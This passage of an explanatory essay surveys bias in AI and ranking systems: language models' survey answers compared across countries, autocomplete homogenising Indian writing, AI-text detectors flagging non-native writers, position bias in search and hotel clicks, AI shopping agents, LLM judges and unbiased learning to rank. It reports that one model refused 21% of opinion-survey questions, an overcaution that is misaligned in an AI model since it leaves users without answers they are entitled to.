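Those models are long out of date, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 47 questions from the European Social Survey. They put each question to each model 20 times and compared its most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. To score a model against a person on a question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from one.

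Averaged across the models, Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, nearly half a step on a five-point scale. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, who had the lowest score of any social group. People with more education or money also scored higher. Wightman and colleagues then reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics, including education, income and religion. The gaps between countries hardly shrank, so Bulgaria's low score doesn't come from having, say, fewer graduates.

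The models' overall scores, from 0.58 to 0.75, are harder to interpret. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model would score 0.76 by always answering 3 and 0.60 by always answering 1, without representing anyone in particular. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score, tended to choose the midpoint. It also refused 21% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mistral's large model. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the team dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, mostly about controversial topics or specific institutions. The scores therefore leave out some of the subjects on which people would most want to know a model's leanings.

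### Objections to the surveys

A model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, and even between identical runs. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times on only 15% of the European questions, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that the effect of asking in a country's own language varies substantially with the prompt style and with how words are picked from the model's probabilities.

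This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but the comparisons between groups seem more robust. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they changed the prompt format and shuffled the answers. Wightman and colleagues found much the same group patterns after allowing for variation between runs, although the scores changed considerably. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026), which has models answer as schoolteachers, also found consistent answers when the prompt described the teacher more narrowly.

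Another objection is that a model has no duty to share its users' opinions. Santurkar and colleagues largely agree. A model that matched a group perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices, and no model can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on guns. Some of the European questions concerned gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either refused to answer these or supported equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suspect this explains some of the lower scores among religious people. A company could reasonably defend such answers, in which case the gap would reflect its policy rather than a mistake.

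But that defence works only where a company has made a choice. It's hard to see why anyone would want a chatbot to be almost certain that democracy matters more than the economy. On a question like that, a chatbot could describe the range of views instead of picking one, though it would get no credit for this on a multiple-choice test.

Telling the model whose view to give helps only partly. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would respond, the answers moved closer to Russian ones overall. But on sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, while the shares of actual Russians choosing those answers were 31% and 42%. Americans were just as likely as Russians to call it unacceptable. The model had produced a stereotype, which it explained by citing Orthodox morality. Asking in Russian didn't help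 either, since the answers stayed closer to those of Americans and Canadians.

Santurkar and colleagues found a similar problem among groups inside the United States. Most models improved somewhat when the prompt described a group, but the gaps between groups remained. Country is also a crude description of a person. In the European study, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's alignment scores, depending on the model.

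### Writing with AI suggestions

Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leanings they found with multiple-choice tests also appear in ordinary use. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) come closer to ordinary use in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, an experiment on autocomplete. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. A random selection of participants in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

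With suggestions, the Indians' average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds (35%) and the Americans' from 232 to 161 (about 30%). The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, but Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that the Americans benefited more, because the Indians accepted more suggestions (25% against 19%) and wrote fewer words per second per accepted suggestion. This is weak evidence, because dividing speed by the number of suggestions accepted gives a low figure for anyone who accepts many. The Indians did edit suggestions in slightly more of their texts (63.5% against 59.4%), which suggests a somewhat worse fit.

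The evidence on style is better. A simple classifier distinguished Indian from American texts 90.6% of the time when people wrote unaided and 83.5% when they had suggestions. For the emails, where writers had no reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, not far above guessing. The suggestions also moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than the other way round. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

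Some of the loss is visible in the texts. Indians who wrote about Diwali without GPT-4o's suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

GPT-4o wrote about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so part of the Indians' larger shift may come from heavier use. The shift would still be real for the Indian writers. Agarwal and colleagues propose that writing tools ask users for samples of their own prose, which would give a model more information about them than their nationality does.

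### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

Language models can also cause trouble for people who never used one. Many programs for detecting AI-written text rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it))

N is the number of tokens, which can be words or parts of words. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does English written with a limited vocabulary.

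Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, their rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. These changes support the explanation that simpler vocabulary makes false flags more likely, but the samples were small, and the two sets of writers differed in more than their first language.

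Teachers were already using such tools. In The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), a lecturer says the detector from Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, kept flagging international students. One of them immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, which convinced the lecturer that the tool was wrong. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin replied to the research that its own detector showed a significant gap only on texts below its 300-word minimum.

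Later tests disagree, partly because they cover different detectors and languages. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three popular tools on 72 journal abstracts and again found a disadvantage for non-native authors, but inferred native language from the country of an author's institution. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise a similar inference in another study, since many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking a language other than English.

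The bias seems to be absent in Czech. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic disadvantage for non-native writers, whose essays were less predictable than native pupils' essays. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable and grammatical mistakes make it less so, and the mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, which has many word endings. But when the team measured Liang and colleagues' English essays with a newer language model, the TOEFL essays were still the more predictable ones. The Czech result limits how far the 2023 finding extends but does not overturn it.

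*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers from a commercial editing service that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT's release, 13 publicly available detectors of AI-generated text had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Editing by native speakers lowered the rate for one detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised it for another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%. If the detectors had simply penalised non-native English, editing should have lowered both rates. The study includes no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show whether either rate is unusually high.

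Commercial detectors do much better on some kinds of text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three on 1,992 human passages and found false positive rates below 3% in every genre, and below 1% for the best, Pangram. But they tuned the thresholds on the same passages, and the genres were news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. A university can't infer from these results how often Pangram would wrongly flag the work of a student writing in a second language.

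Detectors can also miss AI-written text. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) found that four open-source detectors did so especially often when the text imitated the style of under-represented groups.

Polishing one's English with ChatGPT, as the 2023 study might have led a writer to do, has become risky. Du and Koga cite an experiment in which detectors correctly classified 97% to 100% of human-written letters, but flagged 75% to 85% of them as AI-written after ChatGPT polished them. Whether such a flag is a false accusation depends on whether the school or journal allows AI editing.

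## Do people click on what is best or on what comes first?

In the 1980s, most American travel agents booked flights through Sabre, which belonged to American Airlines, or Apollo, which belonged to United. The agent entered a route and a date and got a list of flights, two to five per screen. About 90% of bookings were for flights on the first screen.

One of the ranking rules put foreign airlines at a disadvantage, as Friedman and Nissenbaum pointed out in *Bias in Computer Systems*. It preferred trips on a single carrier, which seems harmless because changing airlines halfway is a nuisance. American Airlines and United could take a passenger all the way to Denver themselves. A foreign airline that flew to New York but had no routes inside the United States had to share the trip with a U.S. carrier, so that trip appeared further down the list.

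In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to order flights. The preference for single-carrier flights survived because it named no airline. In the 1990s the Department of Transportation required every system to offer at least one display without that preference. It let the regulations lapse in 2004, after the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.

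The first screen may also have held the most convenient flights, so the 90% figure doesn't prove that position caused the bookings. To separate the two explanations, someone has to show the same items in a different order.

### Reordered search results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) at Cornell University tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the first round, which produced 29 usable recordings, everyone saw the results in Google's own order. Students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more.

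In the second round, with 16 usable recordings, six students saw the original order, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected anything. Other people judged how relevant each result looked. These are the pages, from the original and swapped orders together, on which a student clicked on just one of the top two results:

| Judges' opinion | Clicked on the first | Clicked on the second |
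|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |

The more relevant result got the click 34 times out of 36 when it came first and 9 times out of 24 when it came second. This difference was statistically significant in both groups, but the test treats each click as independent, and all these clicks came from 11 students. The results are convincing evidence that coming first attracts clicks, but they give only a rough guess at how much.

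The students also responded to relevance. When the order of the results was reversed, they looked at more results, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues report in *In Google we trust* that students who got worse rankings examined them more closely but were still less successful.

Joachims and colleagues called the preference for the first result "trust bias", on the theory that students trusted Google to put the best page on top. In the journal version, *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search* (2007), they present trust as a conjecture. Treating it as a conjecture seems right. In the first round, students who clicked on the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. The others may have trusted Google, or they may have found something good enough and stopped reading.

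Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was shown second and 50% when it was shown last. Position had more effect than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had much more effect on where they clicked. Most of the students were studying library and information management or a related subject, so they were probably better at searching than most people.

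### Randomly ordered hotels

A much larger experiment took place on the travel site Expedia. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches from 2012 and 2013. In about a third of them, Expedia listed the hotels in random order, so a hotel's place on the page did not depend on its quality.

The average page had 27 hotels and got slightly more than one click, which gives each hotel a chance of about 4%. Compared with hotels in 21st place or lower, the click rate was higher by:

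- 6.2 percentage points in places 1 to 5
- 2.7 points in places 6 to 10
- 1.4 points in places 11 to 15
- 0.8 points in places 16 to 20

Once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. Booking rates after a click on a hotel in the top five and on one below 20th place differed by less than 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6. This is some evidence against trust in the ranking as the explanation. If people had been clicking on poor hotels just because they came first, more of them should have changed their minds after reading the details.

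Ursu also tested whether people click on higher-ranked hotels because they expect them to be better. Expedia often filled the fifth place with an advert for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushed the fifth-ranked hotel into sixth place. That hotel still had the same four hotels ranked above it, so expectations about its quality shouldn't change. People still clicked on it less, and Ursu concludes that position matters because looking further down takes effort. I don't think this settles the question, because the advert might have distracted people from the hotel below it.

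The results may differ from those of the Google experiment because the decisions differ. A click on a search result takes a few seconds, while these hotels cost an average of $160 a night, and Expedia's list already shows the price, stars and review score. The data are also not a random sample of searches. They include only searches with at least one click, so people who gave up are missing, and they overrepresent searches that ended in a booking.

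When Expedia used its own ranking, hotels higher in the list got more clicks and more bookings per click, because the site puts hotels that suit the customer near the top. An analyst with only those records would mistake some of the effect of a hotel's quality for an effect of its position. Earlier studies without random ordering had valued a move of one place up the list at up to $35. Ursu's dissertation estimates the value at $2.64 on average, and the published version, Ursu (2018), at $1.92.

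### The examination model

Most attempts to describe such clicks mathematically start from an assumption that Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, set out. A user clicks on an item if, and only if, they look at it and find it relevant. In the simplest version, the chance of looking depends only on the item's position:

P(click) = examination probability × relevance

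Relevance here means the chance that a user who looks at an item finds it relevant. Suppose an item with a relevance of 0.4 is at the top of the page, where everyone looks (examination probability 1.0), and gets 40 clicks in 100 page views. An item with a relevance of 0.6 is lower down, where half of the users look (0.5), and gets 30. Judged by clicks alone, the less relevant item seems better. An item in the lower position would need a relevance above 0.8 to get more clicks than the top one. Correcting for position requires the examination probabilities, which can't be worked out from click counts alone.

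The cascade model makes a different assumption about how people read. They start at the top, click on the first relevant item and stop, so an item's chance of being seen depends on what is above it:

P(click on item k) = relevance of k × Π (1 − relevance of each item above k)

With the same two items in first and second place, the top one again gets 40 clicks. The other 60 users move on to the second item, and 60% of them click on it, which gives it 36 clicks. If the top item had a relevance of 0.9, only 10 users would reach the second item, and it would get 6 clicks. In the simpler model, the second item would get 30 clicks regardless of what was above it.

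Trust bias can mislead even people who look at everything. Suppose 100 users look at both items and click on whatever they find relevant, but trust also makes them click on the top item in 40% of the cases where it isn't relevant. If 40 users find the worse item relevant and 60 find the better one relevant, the worse item gets 40 + 24 = 64 clicks at the top, and the better one gets 60 below it.

| Clicks per 100 page views | Worse item on top | Better item below | Better item on top | Worse item below |
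|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position alone | 40 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Cascade | 40 | 36 | 60 | 16 |
| Trust, everyone looks at both | 64 | 60 | 76 | 40 |

The eye-tracking results don't fit any of these models perfectly. Students looked further down when the page was reversed, which shouldn't happen if position alone determines where people look. The cascade model can explain this, because people who find bad results at the top keep going down the list. But about half the time, students had already looked at the result just below the one they clicked on, which a strict cascade rules out. Neither model explains why someone who has read both results would pick the less relevant one, if some students did that.

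### When the order is worth following

Choosing the first item is often sensible. On the 85 pages that Joachims and colleagues showed in Google's original order, judges comparing the top two results preferred the first on 36 and the second on 20, and rated them equal on 29. A student who always chose the first would have done fairly well without reading anything. This shortcut serves users poorly when the order is wrong, or when whoever sets it has an interest in the outcome, as American and United did.

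The harm from ranking the right result low also depends on the task. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) tested what happens when the right result is lower on the page. People took longer and succeeded less often, especially when they were looking for a piece of information. In those searches they tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant. Someone looking for a particular homepage can usually recognise it from the listing, so a low position does less harm.

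Attention also depends on how many results fit on the screen. In the Cornell experiment only five or six fitted, and attention dropped sharply after those. Once students had scrolled, they gave the remaining results fairly similar attention. A phone shows fewer results at once, so the drop probably comes earlier. Niu and colleagues also cite research in which some users looked only at the top few results while others read well down the page. A single examination probability for "second place" is therefore an average, and may be wrong for any particular group of users.

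### AI shopping agents

People increasingly let AI agents choose for them. An agent that receives the whole list as text doesn't have to scroll, so one might expect the order not to affect its choice.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this with a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, with positions, prices, ratings and labels shuffled at random. All three models preferred the top row. GPT-4.1 also strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini, it offset an increase of about 17%.

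The position effects persisted when the models got a plain text list, so the page layout can't be the whole cause. In that list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first place and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. However, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's best position can change suddenly when a model is updated.

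Even with only two options, models differ in whether they favour the first or the second. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools with neutral descriptions. The OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude did so in only 21%. But in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), every model tested, including a Claude model, almost always picked the first of two identical pairs of headphones at the same price. So it isn't safe to assume that Claude prefers the second option across versions and tasks.

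Buecheler and colleagues then raised the price of the first product until the model switched to the other. The price-sensitive models switched after an increase of at most 3.2%. GPT-4o mini required an increase of 14%, and two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, required more than 80%. A small price increase can therefore be enough to change the choice of a model that seems always to pick the first of two identical products. When the products differed in price or in their sales claims, GPT-4o chose the first in 56.3% of trials, while Llama-3.1-8B still did so in about 97%.

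It isn't clear whether AI agents are more biased than people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models and 30 people choose between pairs of products. Order shifted the people's choices by 4 percentage points. The models' responses to order, price, ratings and sales messages were often several times larger than the people's, and the largest exceeded 90 points. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a song-choosing experiment in which most models chose almost evenly across the list and people had the stronger ranking bias. The length of the list could explain the disagreement, because people can easily compare two products but few will carefully consider every song on a long list.

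### Language models as judges

Researchers also use language models to judge which of two texts is better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs of such comparisons with older models. The models chose the first text anywhere from 11% of the time, for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries, to 92%, for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% and 49% of the time.

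Order effects can produce false findings about other preferences. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions less than those by other models. But the order in which the texts appeared decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions, against 26% of the others. Among the comparisons where it picked the same text in both orders, the difference almost disappeared.

Showing every pair in both orders is therefore essential, but the average can still mislead. A judge that always picks the first text gives each text exactly half of the wins, as if the two were equally good. Distinguishing this bias from a real tie requires checking how often the verdict changes when the order is reversed.

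## Can a ranking system learn what is relevant from biased clicks?

Search engines and online shops train their rankers on clicks because clicks are plentiful and come from users. Expert ratings are expensive, and outside experts can't sensibly rate the results when people search their own email. But a ranker that treats clicks as a direct measure of relevance tends to keep the existing order, because whatever came first got the most clicks. A field called unbiased learning to rank tries to remove the effect of position.

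In the earlier example, an item with a relevance of 0.4 got 40 clicks in 100 page views at the top of the page, while an item with a relevance of 0.6 got only 30 lower down. Anyone who knows the examination probabilities of the two positions, 1 and 0.5, can work out the relevance of both items from their clicks.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the examination probability of the position where it happened. For an item that appeared n times,

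estimated relevance = (1/n) × Σ (click / examination probability)

where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. The proof that this works is short:

1. In the examination model, the expected value of a click is examination probability × relevance.
2. Dividing by the examination probability cancels it, so the expected value of a weighted click is the relevance.
3. The average of n weighted clicks has the same expected value, so it is right on average.

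Each click on the lower item counts double, to make up for the users who would have clicked if they had looked. The lower item's estimated relevance is 0.30/0.5 = 0.6 and the top item's is 0.40/1.0 = 0.4, so the more relevant item now comes first.

If the site wrongly believes that 80% of users look at the lower position, the estimate is 0.30/0.8 = 0.375, and the worse item stays on top. Any figure below 75% would have put these two items in the right order. Using raw clicks is equivalent to assuming that all users look at every position.

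In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) use the same weights to judge a ranking that no user has seen. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so lower is better. Suppose 100 people make the same search, and the two relevant pages are in first place (examination probability 1) and fourth place (0.25), so they get 100 and 25 clicks. A new ranker would move the fourth-place page to first and the first-place page to second.

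| | True score | Score from raw clicks | Score from weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing order | 1 + 4 = 5 | (100 × 1 + 25 × 4) / 100 = 2 | (100 × 1 + 100 × 4) / 100 = 5 |
| New order | 2 + 1 = 3 | (100 × 2 + 25 × 1) / 100 = 2.25 | (100 × 2 + 100 × 1) / 100 = 3 |

Raw clicks favour the old order, and weighted clicks correctly favour the new one. Results without clicks add nothing to the score, so nobody has to decide whether a user rejected a result or never saw it. The method also doesn't need repeated searches, because even a single click can be weighted. That matters for email and other personal searches, which people rarely repeat word for word.

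Users also click by mistake. Suppose a user who has seen a result clicks on it with probability a if it is relevant and probability b if it is not. The weighted average is then b + (a − b) × relevance. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the two items in the first example would get estimates of 0.46 and 0.64 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. Both estimates are too high, but the order is still correct, as it will be as long as a is greater than b and neither depends on position.

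### Finding the examination probabilities

The most direct way to measure examination probabilities is to shuffle the results at random for some users, as Expedia did, and compare the average click rate at each position, but those users get a useless ranking.

Joachims and colleagues change the page less. They swap the top result with one other result and compare the clicks that the same item gets in each position. If the item with a relevance of 0.4 gets 40 clicks at the top and 20 lower down, the lower position has half the examination probability of the top one. Only this ratio matters, because multiplying all the probabilities by the same number wouldn't change the order of the items.

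Swapping neighbouring results disturbs the ranking even less, since no result moves more than one place. These swaps can be used to estimate how much attention each position gets relative to the one above it, and the ratios can then be multiplied. If second place gets 50% of the attention of first place, and third place gets 80% of the attention of second, then third place gets 40% of the attention of first. But an error in any ratio affects the estimates for every position below it.

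A site's records may already contain swaps, for example because it tested two rankers at once and they put the same page in different places. Using these swaps doesn't require any further change to what users see. But the page may have moved for a reason that also affects clicks. If a search engine puts a football club's website first on match days, the extra clicks come partly from the match, and the calculation would count them all as an effect of position.

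Joachims and colleagues tested their method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 places, and found that the probability that a user examined a result fell to about 0.12 of its value at the top. They then trained two rankers on about 7,200 ordinary clicks, one with weights and one without. They compared the two by mixing their results into a single list and counting which ranker's results got more clicks. The weighted ranker won on 95 searches, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranker, by 87 to 48 with 83 ties.

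This is good evidence that weighting helped on that site, though the ranker it had to improve on was a simple one.

### Large weights on rare clicks

Lower positions get few clicks, and each of those clicks gets a large weight. The next table shows what happens to the estimate for an item with a relevance of 0.6 that appears 100 times in the same position:

| Examination probability | Weight of each click | Expected clicks | Standard error of the estimate |
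|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.54 |

In the last row, no clicks would give an estimate of 0, one click 0.5 and two clicks 1. The method is still right on average, but an estimate from only 100 page views can be far off.

A common remedy, clipping, sets a minimum for the examination probability. This makes estimates steadier but less accurate on average. With a minimum of 0.1, each click in the last row would count 10 times instead of 50, and the standard error would fall to 0.11. But the average estimate would fall to 0.12, too far below the true 0.6 to justify the steadier estimates.

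Joachims and colleagues studied this trade-off with simulated clicks on search results that people had rated for Yahoo. With few clicks, the ranker trained on raw clicks did better than the weighted one. With more clicks, the weighted ranker came close to one trained on all the human ratings, while the raw-click ranker hardly improved. More data reduces random error but not the systematic error in raw clicks.

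They also tested the method with deliberately wrong examination probabilities. It tolerated overestimates for the lower positions, which leave some of the old bias in place. Underestimates could do real damage, because they make a few stray clicks at the bottom of the page count as strong evidence of relevance.

### Learning relevance and position together

Many companies avoid a separate experiment by using a two-tower model, which estimates relevance and the effect of position from the same clicks. One neural network (the relevance tower) receives a description of the item and the search. Another (the bias tower) receives the position, and sometimes also the type of device or the height of the item on the screen. The model adds their outputs to predict a click:

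P(click) = σ(position effect + relevance), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

After training, the company discards the bias tower and ranks items by the relevance tower alone. Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex have used such models.

In this formula, each position multiplies the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) by a fixed factor. But different factors can fit the same clicks. Suppose item A always appears first and gets clicks in 40% of page views, while item B always appears second and gets clicks in 30%.

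| Effect of second place on the odds | B's click rate if it came first | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | A |
| Halves them | 46% | B |
| Quarters them | 63% | B |

All three rows match the records perfectly, so more page views of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. A single experiment that shows A second would be enough. If A then gets clicks in 25% of page views, its odds of a click have fallen from 2/3 to 1/3, so second place halves the odds and B is the better item.

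*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) works out exactly when a two-tower model can separate the effect of relevance from the effect of position. Two positions are linked if some item has appeared in both for the same search. If these links connect all the positions, directly or through other positions, there is only one solution, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the order. No item has to appear in every position. For four positions, links between first and second, second and third, and third and fourth are enough. Without the link between second and third, the model could rate all the items in third and fourth place higher or lower without changing its fit to the clicks.

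A model can estimate the effect of position by comparing similar items instead of identical ones. If two nearly identical hotels appear in first and fifth place, and the model must give similar hotels similar relevance, it can attribute the difference in their clicks to position. Hager and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks as the hotels become more alike. In their simulations, models that relied on item descriptions recovered the position effects exactly, even when the ranker never changed its order.

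This is harder with real data. The more details a model uses to describe each hotel, the fewer near-twins there will be. Extra inputs to the bias tower also multiply the number of links it needs. With five positions, three types of content and two types of device, the model must connect 30 combinations instead of five positions.

### Distortion by a good ranker

Earlier studies had found, oddly, that two-tower models performed worse when the clicks they learned from were collected by a better ranker. This would be a problem for any company that keeps improving its search engine.

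Hager and colleagues trace much of the effect to models that can't describe users' behaviour correctly. Suppose a travel site's old ranker used data on which hotels had just been renovated and put them first, but its new model doesn't receive that data. The renovated hotels get more clicks than the new model predicts. Since nearly all of them are at the top, the model can fit the extra clicks by overestimating the effect of position. It then overcorrects for position and scores hotels lower down too highly.

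To test this, they used data from Bing to simulate a million searches. When the new model could describe the simulated users correctly, the quality of the old ranker made no difference. When they gave it only 100 of the 136 item features that the old ranker had used, its estimates of the position effects were wrong, and the error grew as the old ranker's order became less random. The same problem occurred when the model was too simple to represent the users' preferences.

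Part of the earlier finding came from how the experiments were set up. To imitate an excellent ranker, researchers had sorted the results by the experts' ratings, which the new model couldn't fully predict from its input features. When Hager and colleagues used a trained ranker instead, the effect was much smaller.

Another method weighted each record by the inverse of the probability that the old ranker would put that item in that position. This removed the extra distortion if the ranker had sometimes varied its order, but had no effect if it never had. It also left the error caused by the model's own limitations.

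Describing items in more detail makes a model less likely to leave out information the old ranker used, but it also leaves fewer similar items to compare. Showing some results in random order would help with both problems, but the people who see them would get a worse ranking.

### The test on Baidu's search log

Most of these methods did well in simulations where the artificial users behaved as the method assumed. The Chinese search engine Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing records of 1.2 billion searches from April 2022, along with expert ratings for some 7,000 searches. In the first experiments with these data, four methods of correcting for click bias did no better overall than using raw clicks.

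*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt that result. A random order would have scored higher than any of the models in the original study, and one of the corrections used position effects copied from other software instead of measuring Baidu's. More than a fifth of the documents were either "what other people searched" boxes or had no content.

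They removed those documents and trained new models on about 1.8 million searches. Then they ranked the documents for 6,985 searches that the experts had rated from 0 to 4. Their main score, DCG@10, adds up the value of the top ten results and gives more credit to relevant results near the top. They compared the corrections under three ways of training, which differ in how the model learns from its mistakes:

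| Training method | DCG@10 with raw clicks | DCG@10 with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the click on each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Compare all the results on a page | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, which compares pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

A random order scored 6.69. The corrections changed the score by about 0.1 at most, sometimes for the worse, while switching to LambdaRank raised it by about 0.7. The highest score, 9.54, came from BM25, a 1990s formula that rates a page mainly by how often the search words occur in it. Even the click-trained models that received the BM25 score as an input did worse.

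Hager and colleagues also trained six language models from scratch on the clicks. The corrections had a larger effect here and usually lowered the score. The best model used raw clicks and scored 8.48, while the two corrected models with the same kind of training scored 7.45 and 7.80. A two-tower model scored 7.46, somewhat better than its uncorrected counterpart at 7.25. With only one model per method, some of these differences could be due to chance.

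The corrections did improve the prediction of clicks, which suggests that they had picked up a real effect of position. So why didn't the rankings improve? Hager and colleagues consider six explanations:

- **There was no ranking bias to correct.** They reject this one, because four ways of estimating examination probabilities all found a steep drop down the page.
- **The clicks could not separate position from relevance.** They think this unlikely, because the four estimates agreed. But three of the four relied on the same naturally occurring swaps, and Hager and colleagues suspect that Baidu moved those pages for reasons missing from the data. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.
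- **Users behave in more complicated ways than the examination model assumes.** This is surely true, but simpler corrections have still helped in simulations with complicated users.
- **Baidu's ranker was already very good.** A new model would then have little to gain from its clicks. The models that did best tended to agree with Baidu's own order.
- **The test cases differed from the training data.** The models learned from pages in Baidu's top ten, but the experts also rated pages from much further down, and only 13% of the rated searches appeared in the training data.
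- **Experts and users disagree about relevance.** A user may want something that the words of the search don't reveal.

The difference between training and test cases seems the most promising of these explanations, because it could also explain the success of BM25. Almost every page in the top ten probably contains the words of the search, so a model can't learn from clicks on those pages how much the words matter. The experts' list would include many pages without those words. This is a guess, and checking it would require clicks and expert ratings for the same searches.

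The Baidu result doesn't contradict the earlier success on the search engine for scientific articles. That test started from a hand-tuned ranker, measured examination probabilities by deliberately swapping results, and used users' clicks to compare the rankers. Baidu's test started from a much stronger ranker, didn't deliberately swap results, and used expert judgments instead of clicks. A company can't assume that a correction will help just because it predicts clicks better.

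### Corrections for trust and for different users

Dividing clicks by an examination probability can't fully correct for trust in the ranking. In the earlier trust example, moving from first to second place reduced the better item's clicks from 76 to 60 (21%) and the worse item's from 64 to 40 (38%). Because these losses differ, no single weight for second place can correct both items' clicks.

A correction for trust subtracts the clicks that trust adds, then rescales the rest. In the example, trust adds a click in 40% of the cases where the top item isn't relevant, so the top item's click rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × relevance. The two items' relevance is therefore (0.76 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.6 and (0.64 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.4. This works, but the site must now estimate two numbers for each position.

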